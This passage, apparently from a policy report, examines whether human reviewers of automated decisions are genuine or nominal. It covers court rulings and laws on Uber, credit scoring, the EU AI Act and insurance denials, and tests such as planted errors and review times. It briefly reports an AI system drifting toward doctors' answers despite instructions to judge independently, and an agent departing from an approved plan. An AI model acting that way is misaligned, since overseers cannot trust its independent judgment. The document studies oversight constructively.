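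In 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted that Uber's decision process included meaningful human intervention, according to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*. But the drivers had not contested Uber's description of the process, and Dutch civil courts treat an uncontested statement as proven (EU Law Analysis, 2021).

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached the opposite conclusion about three of the drivers in April 2023. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, Uber had not explained how its employees influenced the decisions, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted those drivers or let them respond. The court also had no examples or figures for cases in which the risk team talked to a blocked driver before deciding whether to close the account. Uber had therefore not shown that the team's work was much more than a "purely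 symbolic act", as WageIndicator's *Uber / Drivers* puts it.

Uber had interviewed the other driver before closing the account, and the court found this enough to make human intervention plausible. An interview is useful evidence because it gives a reviewer information that the software may not have. But it doesn't prove that the interviewer was willing or able to disagree with the software.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had not proved its human reviews were real. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) slightly overstates this by summarising the judgment as a finding that the reviews were only symbolic. A company with the same team and better records might have won, so a company that wants to rely on its reviewers now has good reason to document what they do.

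The same judgments also gave companies a reason to add a reviewer. The drivers wanted to know how the algorithms worked, but the court held that the GDPR gives people a right to this explanation only when a decision is solely automated, so the driver who had been to an interview lost this claim. Metikoš objects that an algorithm can be crucial to a decision even when a person formally makes it, and prefers the broader reading that Austria's data protection authority adopted in 2020.

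For the other three drivers, the court rejected Uber's argument that trade secrets justified withholding everything. Uber did not fully comply with the order. In October 2023 the district court found that it owed €584,000 in penalties, at €4,000 a day, according to WageIndicator's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply* (2023).

On the day of the Uber judgments, the appeal court also ruled on Ola, another ride-hailing company. Biber (2024) reports in *Between Humans and Machines* that, across the Uber and Ola cases, the court counted several processes as automated decisions, including assigning rides, calculating prices and producing "fraud probability scores". Treating a score as a decision was a significant step, because a score has no effect until somebody acts on it.

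### When a credit score is the decision

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, took the same step in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores people on how likely they are to repay a loan and sells the scores to lenders. A woman identified as OQ was refused a loan after SCHUFA gave a lender negative information about her. She asked the agency for the data behind her score. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the details secret. It said it only supplied information and that the lenders made the decisions.

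In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU set out three conditions for Article 22 to apply: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. SCHUFA's software produced the score without human help, so the dispute was mainly about whether a score could be a decision with such effects.

The EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score could itself count as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The score therefore significantly affected OQ, the loan applicant, even though the bank sent the refusal.

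The court was also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not, because it generally didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. OQ could have asked both companies without learning why she had been turned down.

This reasoning makes it harder to escape Article 22 by adding a clerk at the bank, because SCHUFA's score can already be an automated decision, however carefully the clerk works. The judgment still allows credit scoring under the exceptions, such as when national law authorises it, although the German court seriously doubted that German law did so validly.

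The judgment leaves open how strongly a lender has to rely on a score. As Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the Court of Justice relied on the German court's description of what banks do. A bank that refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with low scores refuses "almost all" of them, but it is much less clear whether a bank that refuses 60 relies on the score strongly enough.

Clerks who investigate every application might still refuse 98 out of 100 if the score is very accurate. The SCHUFA test can't distinguish them from careless clerks, because it measures only how much influence the score seems to have. That suits a rule about who owes OQ an explanation.

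Some automated selections are not decisions in this sense. The Dutch regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024), advised the government that agencies may use software to select cases for closer review without a special law, provided a meaningful human assessment follows. Agencies must first investigate and deal with the risk of discrimination. A tax office could therefore let software choose which returns an inspector reads, but it could not treat that selection as proof of fraud.

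### Rulings and fines since 2025

In February 2025 the Court of Justice strengthened the right to an explanation in a case about another credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet Austria. It held that people are entitled to an explanation they can understand of how an automated decision actually used their data, and that a mathematical formula alone is not enough. But the right still covered only automated decisions, so the ruling did not help people whose cases had a genuine human reviewer.

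In August 2026, the Dutch regulator fined Uber €824,990,000, the largest penalty under Article 22. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered 2018 to 2022. Uber's software temporarily suspended drivers for suspected fraud. It also suspended drivers with low customer ratings, and closed their accounts permanently if the ratings stayed low, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

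This case was simpler than the one about the Kraków team because the regulator found no human intervention at all, as CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) notes. The most important part for other companies is that temporary suspensions counted. A driver loses income as soon as the account is blocked, so a careful review a week later comes too late to prevent that loss.

Uber has appealed. It says that suspensions for suspected fraud were generally short and that people reviewed all permanent closures, according to TechRadar's *'A computer should not make decisions on its own'* (2026). Uber and the regulator may partly be talking about different things, since the regulator's finding about permanent closures concerns low ratings rather than fraud. Uber also told the Associated Press that it had dropped the policies years ago (*Uber fined nearly $1 billion by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions*,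 2026).

The foundation WIE International has brought a class action in the Netherlands over how Uber's software sets drivers' pay and allocates rides. The summary in Rechtspraak's *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc* gives only the foundation's claims. If a court accepts them, adding human approval would be impractical, because nobody could carefully review the price of every ride while the passenger waits. Uber would instead have to rely on one of Article 22's exceptions or change how the system works.

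### What the EU AI Act asks of designers and overseers

The GDPR regulates the decision, whereas Article 14 of the EU's AI Act regulates the system that a person is supposed to oversee. It applies to "high-risk" AI, which includes many systems used in hiring, dismissal, credit assessment and policing. Developers must design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. As appropriate to the system and its risks, the people in charge must be able to:

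- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override its output
- stop it safely

When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though the law allows some exceptions for police and border authorities. A separate article requires an organisation that uses a high-risk system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

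Article 14 is the most detailed of the main legal standards, and the only one to address automation bias directly. But awareness of the bias is a weak remedy, since Skitka's students followed an aid they knew to be fallible. Article 14 sets no minimum review time and no share of errors that overseers must catch, so a developer could supply a clear warning and a working override button to a company that gives its staff ten seconds per case. The company might then breach its own duty to support its staff, but the law doesn't specify how much support is enough.

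These rules do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety rules. Article 14 may have some influence before then, since the Dutch regulator cited it as a source of clarification in its draft GDPR guidance, *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025).

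### Britain and California

Britain inherited Article 22 from the EU but replaced it on 5 February 2026. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. That puts into law what the European guidelines only recommended. The act doesn't define "meaningful", but anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. A minister can also make regulations about which cases count.

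Britain also now lets companies automate significant decisions if they provide safeguards, unless the decision uses especially sensitive data such as health records, according to Mondaq's *UK data reform becomes reality*. Companies must tell people about the decision and let them respond, contest it and ask for a human to intervene. A British company has less reason to keep a reviewer in name only, because it can legally do without one. But people who don't know how to contest a decision lose some of the protection that the old rule gave them automatically.

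California defines human involvement more precisely. Its privacy regulator's rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decisions. A business avoids them if a reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision (quoted in Faegre Drinker, 2025). The regulator's board approved the rules in July 2025, and the adopted version gave businesses until January 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions.

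An earlier draft, which the California Privacy Protection Agency (2024) considered in March 2024, would have covered much more because it also applied when a person used the output as "a key factor" in deciding. That is close to the SCHUFA test, and a lender could not have avoided it by employing a competent clerk who relied heavily on scores. The agency narrowed the definition after widespread criticism.

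The definitions compare as follows with the five conditions for substantive oversight:

| Condition | EU guidelines on the GDPR | EU AI Act | Britain | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| Independent information | Yes, other factors | Not expressly | Not specified | Yes, other relevant information |
| Competence | Yes | Yes | Not specified | Yes |
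| Authority to refuse | Yes | Yes | Not specified | Yes |
| Motive | Not specified | Only awareness of automation bias | Not specified | Not specified |

A court could still consider how long a reviewer spent on a case when deciding whether the involvement was "meaningful", or whether the reviewer could have analysed anything. But none of these texts sets a minimum time, and a company that pays its reviewers by the case would not automatically fail any of the definitions.

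### Doctors and insurance denials

Many American state laws on AI in health insurance specify who must make the decision to deny coverage, or forbid insurers to rely on AI alone. Seven states passed such laws in 2026, and more than a dozen now have rules on AI in coverage decisions, according to RISE Health's *AI health insurance laws* (2026).

California prohibits health insurance denials based solely on AI, as InsuranceNewsNet's *New California law prohibits using AI as basis to deny health insurance* reports. Nebraska has a similar ban and requires insurers to disclose their use of AI, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026). The word "sole" creates the same difficulty as in Article 22, because an insurer can add a doctor who always agrees with the AI.

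An Arizona rule that was due to take effect in July 2026 requires a licensed physician to make the decision to deny an insurance claim, according to Fox News' *Arizona bans automated insurance claim denials*. Iowa requires a qualified reviewer or a "clinical peer", depending on who asked for the treatment. The insurer's reviewer must give written reasons, and the doctor or hospital receives a statement of the reviewer's qualifications, the National Law Review reports.

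These laws guarantee that reviewers are competent, but Cigna's reviewers were already doctors. Requiring written reasons could do more, because a doctor has to know something about a patient to explain why that patient doesn't need a test. But software can also write the explanation, and the doctor can sign it without reading it.

According to the American Medical Association, Maryland's law requires software to base its conclusions on the patient's own medical history and circumstances rather than on group data, and requires insurers to report every quarter whether they used such tools in denials. The reporting duty covers any "algorithm, or other software tool", so an insurer could not avoid it by arguing, as Cigna does about PxDx, that its system isn't AI. The rule on group data would make it hard to defend a denial based mainly on a prediction like nH Predict's.

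### A reviewer who confirms 400 dismissals a day

In a hypothetical case, a large delivery company uses software to flag couriers for fraud. One reviewer confirms 400 dismissals in an eight-hour day, which leaves 72 seconds for each. The screen shows a fraud score and a one-line reason. The reviewer can also open a courier's trip records but, according to the logs, does so in 20 of the 400 cases. The reviewer is trained and free to refuse a dismissal, and refuses about once a day. Nobody contacts the couriers first.

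The laws would probably treat this arrangement as follows:

| Test | Is the involvement real? | Most important evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, as the Amsterdam court applied it | Probably not for most couriers | Whether anyone contacted the courier, and how the review affected the result |
| SCHUFA | The score may be a decision whatever the reviewer does | 400 of 401 flags led to dismissal |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | It sets duties rather than a yes-or-no test | The software's design, and the reviewer's training, authority and support |
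| Britain | Probably not, but the law leaves room for argument | How much the decision relied on the score |
| California | Yes for the 20, doubtful for the other 380 | Logs showing which records the reviewer opened |

The Amsterdam court assessed the drivers individually, so the company might win against some couriers and lose to others. Its best evidence would be the reviewer's refusals, which at one a day would number about 250 a year. If the files recorded what the reviewer had found, the company could show that its review sometimes changed the outcome. Uber gave the court no comparable evidence. The files would be of little use, though, against a courier whose records the reviewer never opened.

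SCHUFA would apply most clearly if the company bought its fraud scores from another firm, because the judgment addressed a gap in legal protection that arises when one company produces a score and another acts on it. If the company produces the scores itself, a court might extend the same reasoning, or it could just ask whether the reviewer's role was symbolic.

In California, the company could argue that the score and the one-line reason contained all the relevant information. That argument would be hard to defend if the trip records had led to any of the refusals.

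The consequences would also differ. In the EU, the company would have to stop the practice or show that an exception applied. In Britain, it could keep dismissing couriers automatically if it provided the safeguards and did not use especially sensitive data. In California, it would have to follow the rules on notice and consumers' rights.

If the 400 decisions were instead denials of medical treatment, Arizona's rule would require a physician to review them. Maryland's requirement about medical history applies to the software, so a program that processed each patient's record might satisfy it even if the reviewer never read the records.

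Spending ten minutes on each dismissal would take about 67 hours a day and require more than eight full-time reviewers instead of one. Interviewing the couriers would take longer still. To avoid paying for more reviewers, an employer could keep the one it has and improve the paperwork, for example by requiring the reviewer to open every file and tick a box. The logs would then look much better in court, but the reviewer would still have only 72 seconds per file, too little time to read most of it.

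## How can a real review be told from a nominal one, and what improves it?

A log of opened files and ticked boxes can look the same whether the reviewer was careful or not. So can the approval rate, which is usually the easiest figure to collect. Suppose that software makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 30 are wrong. A careful reviewer rejects 27, all of them wrong. A careless one rejects 27 at random without reading anything, and on average catches 27 × 30 ÷ 1,000, or 0.81, of the wrong ones:

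| | Careful reviewer | Careless reviewer, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 97.3% | 97.3% |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 27 | 0.8 |
| Correct recommendations rejected | 0 | 26.2 |
| Wrong recommendations approved | 3 | 29.2 |

The override rate is no more useful, since it is 2.7% for both. Only an extreme rate is informative by itself. If an organisation knows that its software is wrong 3% of the time, a reviewer who approves 1,000 recommendations in a row has almost certainly missed some errors.

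### What to measure instead

Filling in the other rows of the table requires knowing which recommendations were wrong, and in ordinary work nobody knows that. A manager can get around this by seeding known errors among the real cases. If the manager plants 50, the careful reviewer should reject about 45 of them and the careless reviewer about 1. The manager also has to include some recommendations known to be correct, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted error.

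A manager can also recheck a random sample of approvals, which may reveal kinds of error that nobody thought to plant. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends such audits, and also recommends that reviewers record their reasons for agreeing as well as for disagreeing. Audits need large samples because only about three in 100 of the careless reviewer's approvals would be wrong, compared with three in 1,000 of the careful reviewer's.

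Time per case is easy to record but also easy to misread. An average of one minute could mean that a reviewer approved 90 cases instantly and spent ten minutes on each of the other ten, so the organisation should look at the distribution of times. Very short times are strong evidence that no real review took place, but long times prove little because the reviewer may have left the file open while doing something else.

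Logs are also weak evidence that a reviewer used independent information, because a reviewer can open a record without reading it. A better test is to plant errors that are visible only in the underlying records. For example, a courier company could plant a case in which a driver has a high fraud score because of a suspicious detour, but the trip records show that a closed road caused it. A reviewer who refuses to dismiss the driver has probably read the records.

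The organisation should also find out what happens to people who refuse to sign off. It can count how often managers reverse refusals, and compare the bonuses and promotions of staff who refuse often with those of staff who rarely do. If refusing costs people their bonus, reviewers who do well on a test may not review as well in their ordinary work.

### Fake bombs in real luggage

Many airports already plant errors in routine work, using threat image projection. While a screener looks at X-rays of passengers' bags, the system occasionally adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to one of the X-rays. The screener presses a button when something looks suspicious, and the system immediately shows whether the item was fake. If it was, the screener checks the X-ray again without the fake item. If not, staff search the bag. The system records every hit and miss. The European Union requires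 extra training for screeners who score too low, and some airports reward or penalise staff for their scores.

The largest test of the method is *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues. They analysed about 1.2 million projected images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years, and compared the screeners' scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through security. Screeners who did better on the projected images were also more likely to find the real items.

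But the scores overstated how well screeners worked. Screeners found 79% of the items in the covert tests, while their average for projected images rose to around 90% during the study. That rise may partly reflect better skills and may partly have come from seeing the same images repeatedly. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger add in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* that some projected images look artificial, which could undermine the method. The airport's data also had no usable false-alarm rate, because screeners stop many bags for ordinary reasons such as oversized bottles.

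With about 100 images per screener, roughly 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people, which is enough to compare groups. For decisions about individuals, such as compulsory retraining, Buser and colleagues recommend at least 80%, which took an average of 214 images, and ideally more than 90%, which took 481. Screeners saw an average of 345 images in half a year. A few dozen planted errors are enough to identify someone who approves everything, but ranking diligent reviewers takes hundreds.

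Few offices check as many items as an airport does. If planted errors make up 2% of cases, a reviewer who handles 400 cases a day will see 100 planted errors in under three weeks. A reviewer who handles ten a day will need about two years, so the organisation would have to pool results across a team.

Planting errors may also make reviewers better, because it makes errors less rare. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students search for letters that seldom appeared. In one experiment, when the researchers added trials that always contained a target and were followed by feedback, detection in the ordinary trials rose from 68.0% to 75.6%, with no significant rise in false alarms. In another, students looked for both a T and an O, and some got extra trials with only one of the two. Those students improved at finding that letter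 but not the other. A bank that plants only altered account numbers may therefore train its clerks to find those, and learn little about whether they would spot a fake supplier.

A planted error must also be harmless if the reviewer approves it. Anthropic ensured this by changing only the text its testers saw. Putting a fake target into a live strike list would be reckless, because a failure to remove it before the strike could kill people. An army could instead plant the fake target in a copy of the list during an exercise.

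### Would a minimum time help?

Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require at least five seconds between a machine recommending lethal force and the attack. Defences against incoming shells and rockets would be exempt, and commanders could waive the rule if they notified Congress. The rule would make human approval the default, so an army would have to justify each exception.

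The figure comes mainly from research on drivers taking over from automated cars. Drivers given less than about three seconds could not form even a minimal picture of the situation, and after about seven seconds they gained little more. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues against waiting much longer, citing research in which delays of about ten seconds in position updates made it harder to identify friendly forces. This evidence is weaker because working with old data is different from having time to think.

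Five seconds may be enough to notice something odd on a screen, but it is rarely enough to check it. A driver can look up and see the road, whereas an officer reviewing a building has to find a photograph or another record. The group itself calls time "a necessary but insufficient condition". The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado had about a minute, according to the British inquiry, and the 20-second checks reported in Gaza would also have met the five-second rule.

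A five-second minimum would at least take little time, about 83 minutes for 1,000 targets. A more useful minimum would be based on the work the reviewer has to do. If reading a building's record takes 20 seconds, comparing old and new satellite images takes 90, and searching for the address online takes 120, the minimum would be 230 seconds. Reviewing 1,000 buildings would then take about 64 hours, or about six and a half hours for each of ten people. That is feasible when the army chooses the date of its attack, as it did at Minab.

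A minimum review time does not guarantee that reviewers use it. In the research that Becker and colleagues review, making people wait before answering did not stop them from missing rare targets. But time pressure does seem to make reviews worse. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes a pathology experiment in which experts shifted their estimates towards an AI's, and did so more strongly when they were hurried. A minimum time can remove some of that pressure, and planted errors can show whether reviewers use the extra time.

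### Judging before seeing the answer

Reviewers who form their own view first should be less likely to anchor on the machine's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this idea together with two related ones. Their 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals and picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, to replace it with something similar. A simulated AI gave advice that was right 75% of the time. Some participants saw its advice at once. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see it:

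| | Followed the advice when it was wrong | Right when the advice was wrong | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice shown at once | 64% | 8% | 56% |
| Answer first, wait or click | 48% | 27% | 57% |
| No AI | Not applicable | 49% | 42% |

The three delaying methods did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first is better than waiting. All three made people less likely to follow bad advice, but people still did much worse on those cases than participants with no AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that the methods also led people to reject some good advice. Participants found the delaying methods more complex, and those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most.

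Later results are mixed. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 70 American doctors to consult an AI system either before or after making their own diagnosis. Doctors who judged first scored 75% alone and 82% after seeing the AI's opinion. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, but the difference between the groups' final scores was not significant. The AI was good at these cases, so following it usually helped, and the trial is weak evidence of how well doctors would catch its mistakes.

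The same trial exposed a problem with having doctors judge first. Those doctors pasted their answers into the system, which was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering them. Its analysis still appeared to drift towards the doctor's answers, so agreement between the two was weaker evidence than it seemed. An organisation can avoid this by having the software store its answer before it receives the human one.

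*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people assessing psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three methods of this kind failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations. Confidence may explain part of the variation. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people who first disagreed with the AI switched to its answer 82% of the time when they were least confident in their own, and 36% of the time when they were most confident. That analysis covered only 27 participants, but it suggests that answering first does little to protect unsure reviewers, and that confident ones may keep a wrong answer.

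When reviewers judge a case before seeing the system's answer, they have to do the whole task, so the organisation loses much of the time it hoped to save. Doing this for a random tenth of cases would take far less time, and the organisation could also record how often each reviewer abandons a correct answer after seeing a wrong one.

### Fewer approvals

Combining many small approvals into a large one, such as approval of a plan for a whole task, gives reviewers fewer decisions, so they can spend longer on each. Programmers refuse Claude's plans far more often than its permission prompts, though partly for reasons of taste. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for writing tasks. Asking them to identify the plan's assumptions reduced overreliance most, without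 adding mental effort. Asking what would happen if a step changed was less effective, although participants thought it more helpful, and asking both questions was no improvement.

The drawback of approving a whole plan is that one careless approval covers much more. An agent can also depart from the plan after approval, so something else has to check the riskiest steps as they happen.

Another way to improve review is to send people only the cases the software marks as uncertain. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 recommendations are wrong and the staff have 83 hours to review them. If they spend 30 seconds on every case, they might catch 20 errors. If the software instead flags 500 uncertain cases that contain 60 of the errors, the staff can spend ten minutes on each case. Catching 80% of those errors would remove 48, more than twice as many in the same time.

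Nobody would review the other 40 errors, because the software made them with high confidence, as Patriot's did with the Tornado. Staff should also check a random sample of the unflagged cases. About one in 240 of those would be wrong, so a small sample would seldom catch an individual error, but sampling over several months could show that errors were increasing.

People who see the machine's suggestions may also be little help on difficult cases. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports an experiment with 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence. Showing people the model's two most likely answers made them much more accurate when the model was right, but brought no meaningful gain when it was wrong. People who answered smaller parts of the question without seeing the model's answers did not show this pattern, but they gained much less when the model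 was right.

### A second reviewer

Adding another reviewer may not help, since reviewers can share the same information and the same excuses for not looking. Becker and colleagues cite one experiment in which a second searcher reduced misses of rare targets and another in which it did not. They also note that double review may cost too much in practice.

An organisation can make a second review more likely to catch errors by hiding the first reviewer's decision and giving the second reviewer different evidence. For a building on a target list, one officer could check the official record while another tries to identify the building from a recent photograph. If the record lists a military site and the second officer sees a playground, the conflict will be obvious. Reviewing every case this way would roughly double the cost, so it suits decisions that are rare or irreversible.

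### Limits set beforehand

Before a system starts, people can also restrict what it may do. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that people should oversee AI agents in advance as well as react while they work. Advance restrictions suit weapons that move too fast for a veto or may lose contact with their operators. A commander can restrict a weapon to certain kinds of target, a marked area and a fixed period, after which it shuts down.

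If unexpected civilian vehicles turn up at the same rate everywhere, the number a loitering munition meets is proportional to the area it searches multiplied by the time it spends searching. A munition that searches 20 square kilometres for half an hour (10 square-kilometre-hours) will meet about a twentieth as many as one that searches 100 square kilometres for two hours (200 square-kilometre-hours). It will also find fewer enemy vehicles, which is the main military drawback.

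Limits work best when the system enforces them. With an automatic stop at its $2 million account limit, Knight Capital's staff would not have had to diagnose the fault while the losses grew.

The case for such limits rests more on accidents and reasoning than on controlled trials. Limits also depend on accurate information, so a marked area gives no protection if the map shows a school as a barracks. Someone still has to watch for conditions the planners did not foresee. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) argues that a person who monitors a system and has a real ability to intervene may provide better oversight than one who approves every case with little scrutiny. That fits the evidence on rubber-stamping, but Uber's test driver in Tempe could also intervene and did not prevent the crash, so monitoring needs testing as much as approval does.

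### Do people and AI do better together?

On average, a person and a machine working together have not outperformed the better of the two alone, although all of these remedies assume that they can. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To compare different tasks, it used Hedges' *g*, roughly the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary.

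People with AI did better than people alone, with a *g* of 0.64. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 74% of people without it. But the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, with a *g* of −0.23. The result depended heavily on which one was better. When people were better than the AI, combining them produced a gain of 0.46, and when the AI was better, it produced a loss of 0.54. Two tasks from one of the studies show the pattern:

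| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust their own judgement. Someone who can barely recognise a fake review has no good way to tell which of the AI's answers to overrule. Performance losses appeared mainly in tasks where people chose between fixed options, as they do when approving a recommendation. Showing people the AI's confidence or reasons made no significant difference.

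A newer analysis by the same team covers generative AI, such as chatbots, and includes almost none of the earlier studies. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and read the research, and the October version includes 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (−0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most experiments did not test the AI alone. The AI agents may also have misread some papers, since people checked only a small part of their work.

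These averages are evidence against assuming that a final human decision makes a good system safer, but they do not prove that organisations should dismiss their reviewers. The experiments varied widely, and most measured average performance rather than whether people caught the few mistakes that do serious harm. An organisation also may not know in advance whether its staff or its software will be better.

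In the 2026 analysis, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task than when both did all of it, though this is only a correlation. In target review, dividing the work could mean that software searches thousands of images for changes while a person telephones someone who knows the district.

### Proof before deployment

Critics now usually have to show that a review is a formality, often after it has harmed people. Green proposes moving that burden to the government agency, which would have to publish evidence for its planned oversight and win democratic approval before using an algorithm.

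The evidence could come from a trial on past cases with known answers. Suppose an agency tests its reviewers on 2,000 cases, 100 of which its algorithm got wrong. The reviewers catch 60 of those errors but wrongly reject 19 correct recommendations. That leaves 59 mistakes instead of 100, so the review helps. The 19 wrong rejections have to count because effective oversight must also limit the risks that human intervention adds, as *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) stresses.

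Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes something similar for military AI. Before winning a contract, a supplier would have to show that its system met standards for reliability and oversight. A standardized document would list the system's known failures, the uses for which it was unsuitable, and the conditions in which it had passed its tests.

Reviewers may perform better in such trials than in their daily work. They may work unusually hard if they know they are in a trial, and an agency can give them ten minutes per case during it and one minute afterwards. Approval would have to specify the caseload and lapse if the caseload rose, and planted errors would be needed to check that performance lasted. Trials also reveal little about very rare failures. If an algorithm makes a disastrous mistake once in 10,000 cases, a trial of 2,000 will probably contain none.

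Existing law may not require the right evidence. The EU AI Act requires the ability to override a system, but *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) argues that a regulator can hardly verify this ability. Testing how many errors reviewers catch would partly address this problem.

Waiting for proof can do harm too. If officials now get 8% of 20,000 yearly decisions wrong and a new system would get 5% wrong, each year of delay means 600 extra mistakes. Agencies seldom have to prove that their existing staff decide well, so a strict rule requiring proof for new systems could protect a worse method just because it is older. Small trials on decisions that are easy to reverse would reduce that harm.

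Armed forces could not publish everything, since an enemy could exploit a list of known failures. A legislative committee might examine the evidence in private, but outside experts would then have less chance to find mistakes in it. Democratic approval also does not guarantee that an unpopular minority will be protected. An elected government introduced Robodebt, and voters who never claimed benefits had little reason to study how the scheme calculated debts.
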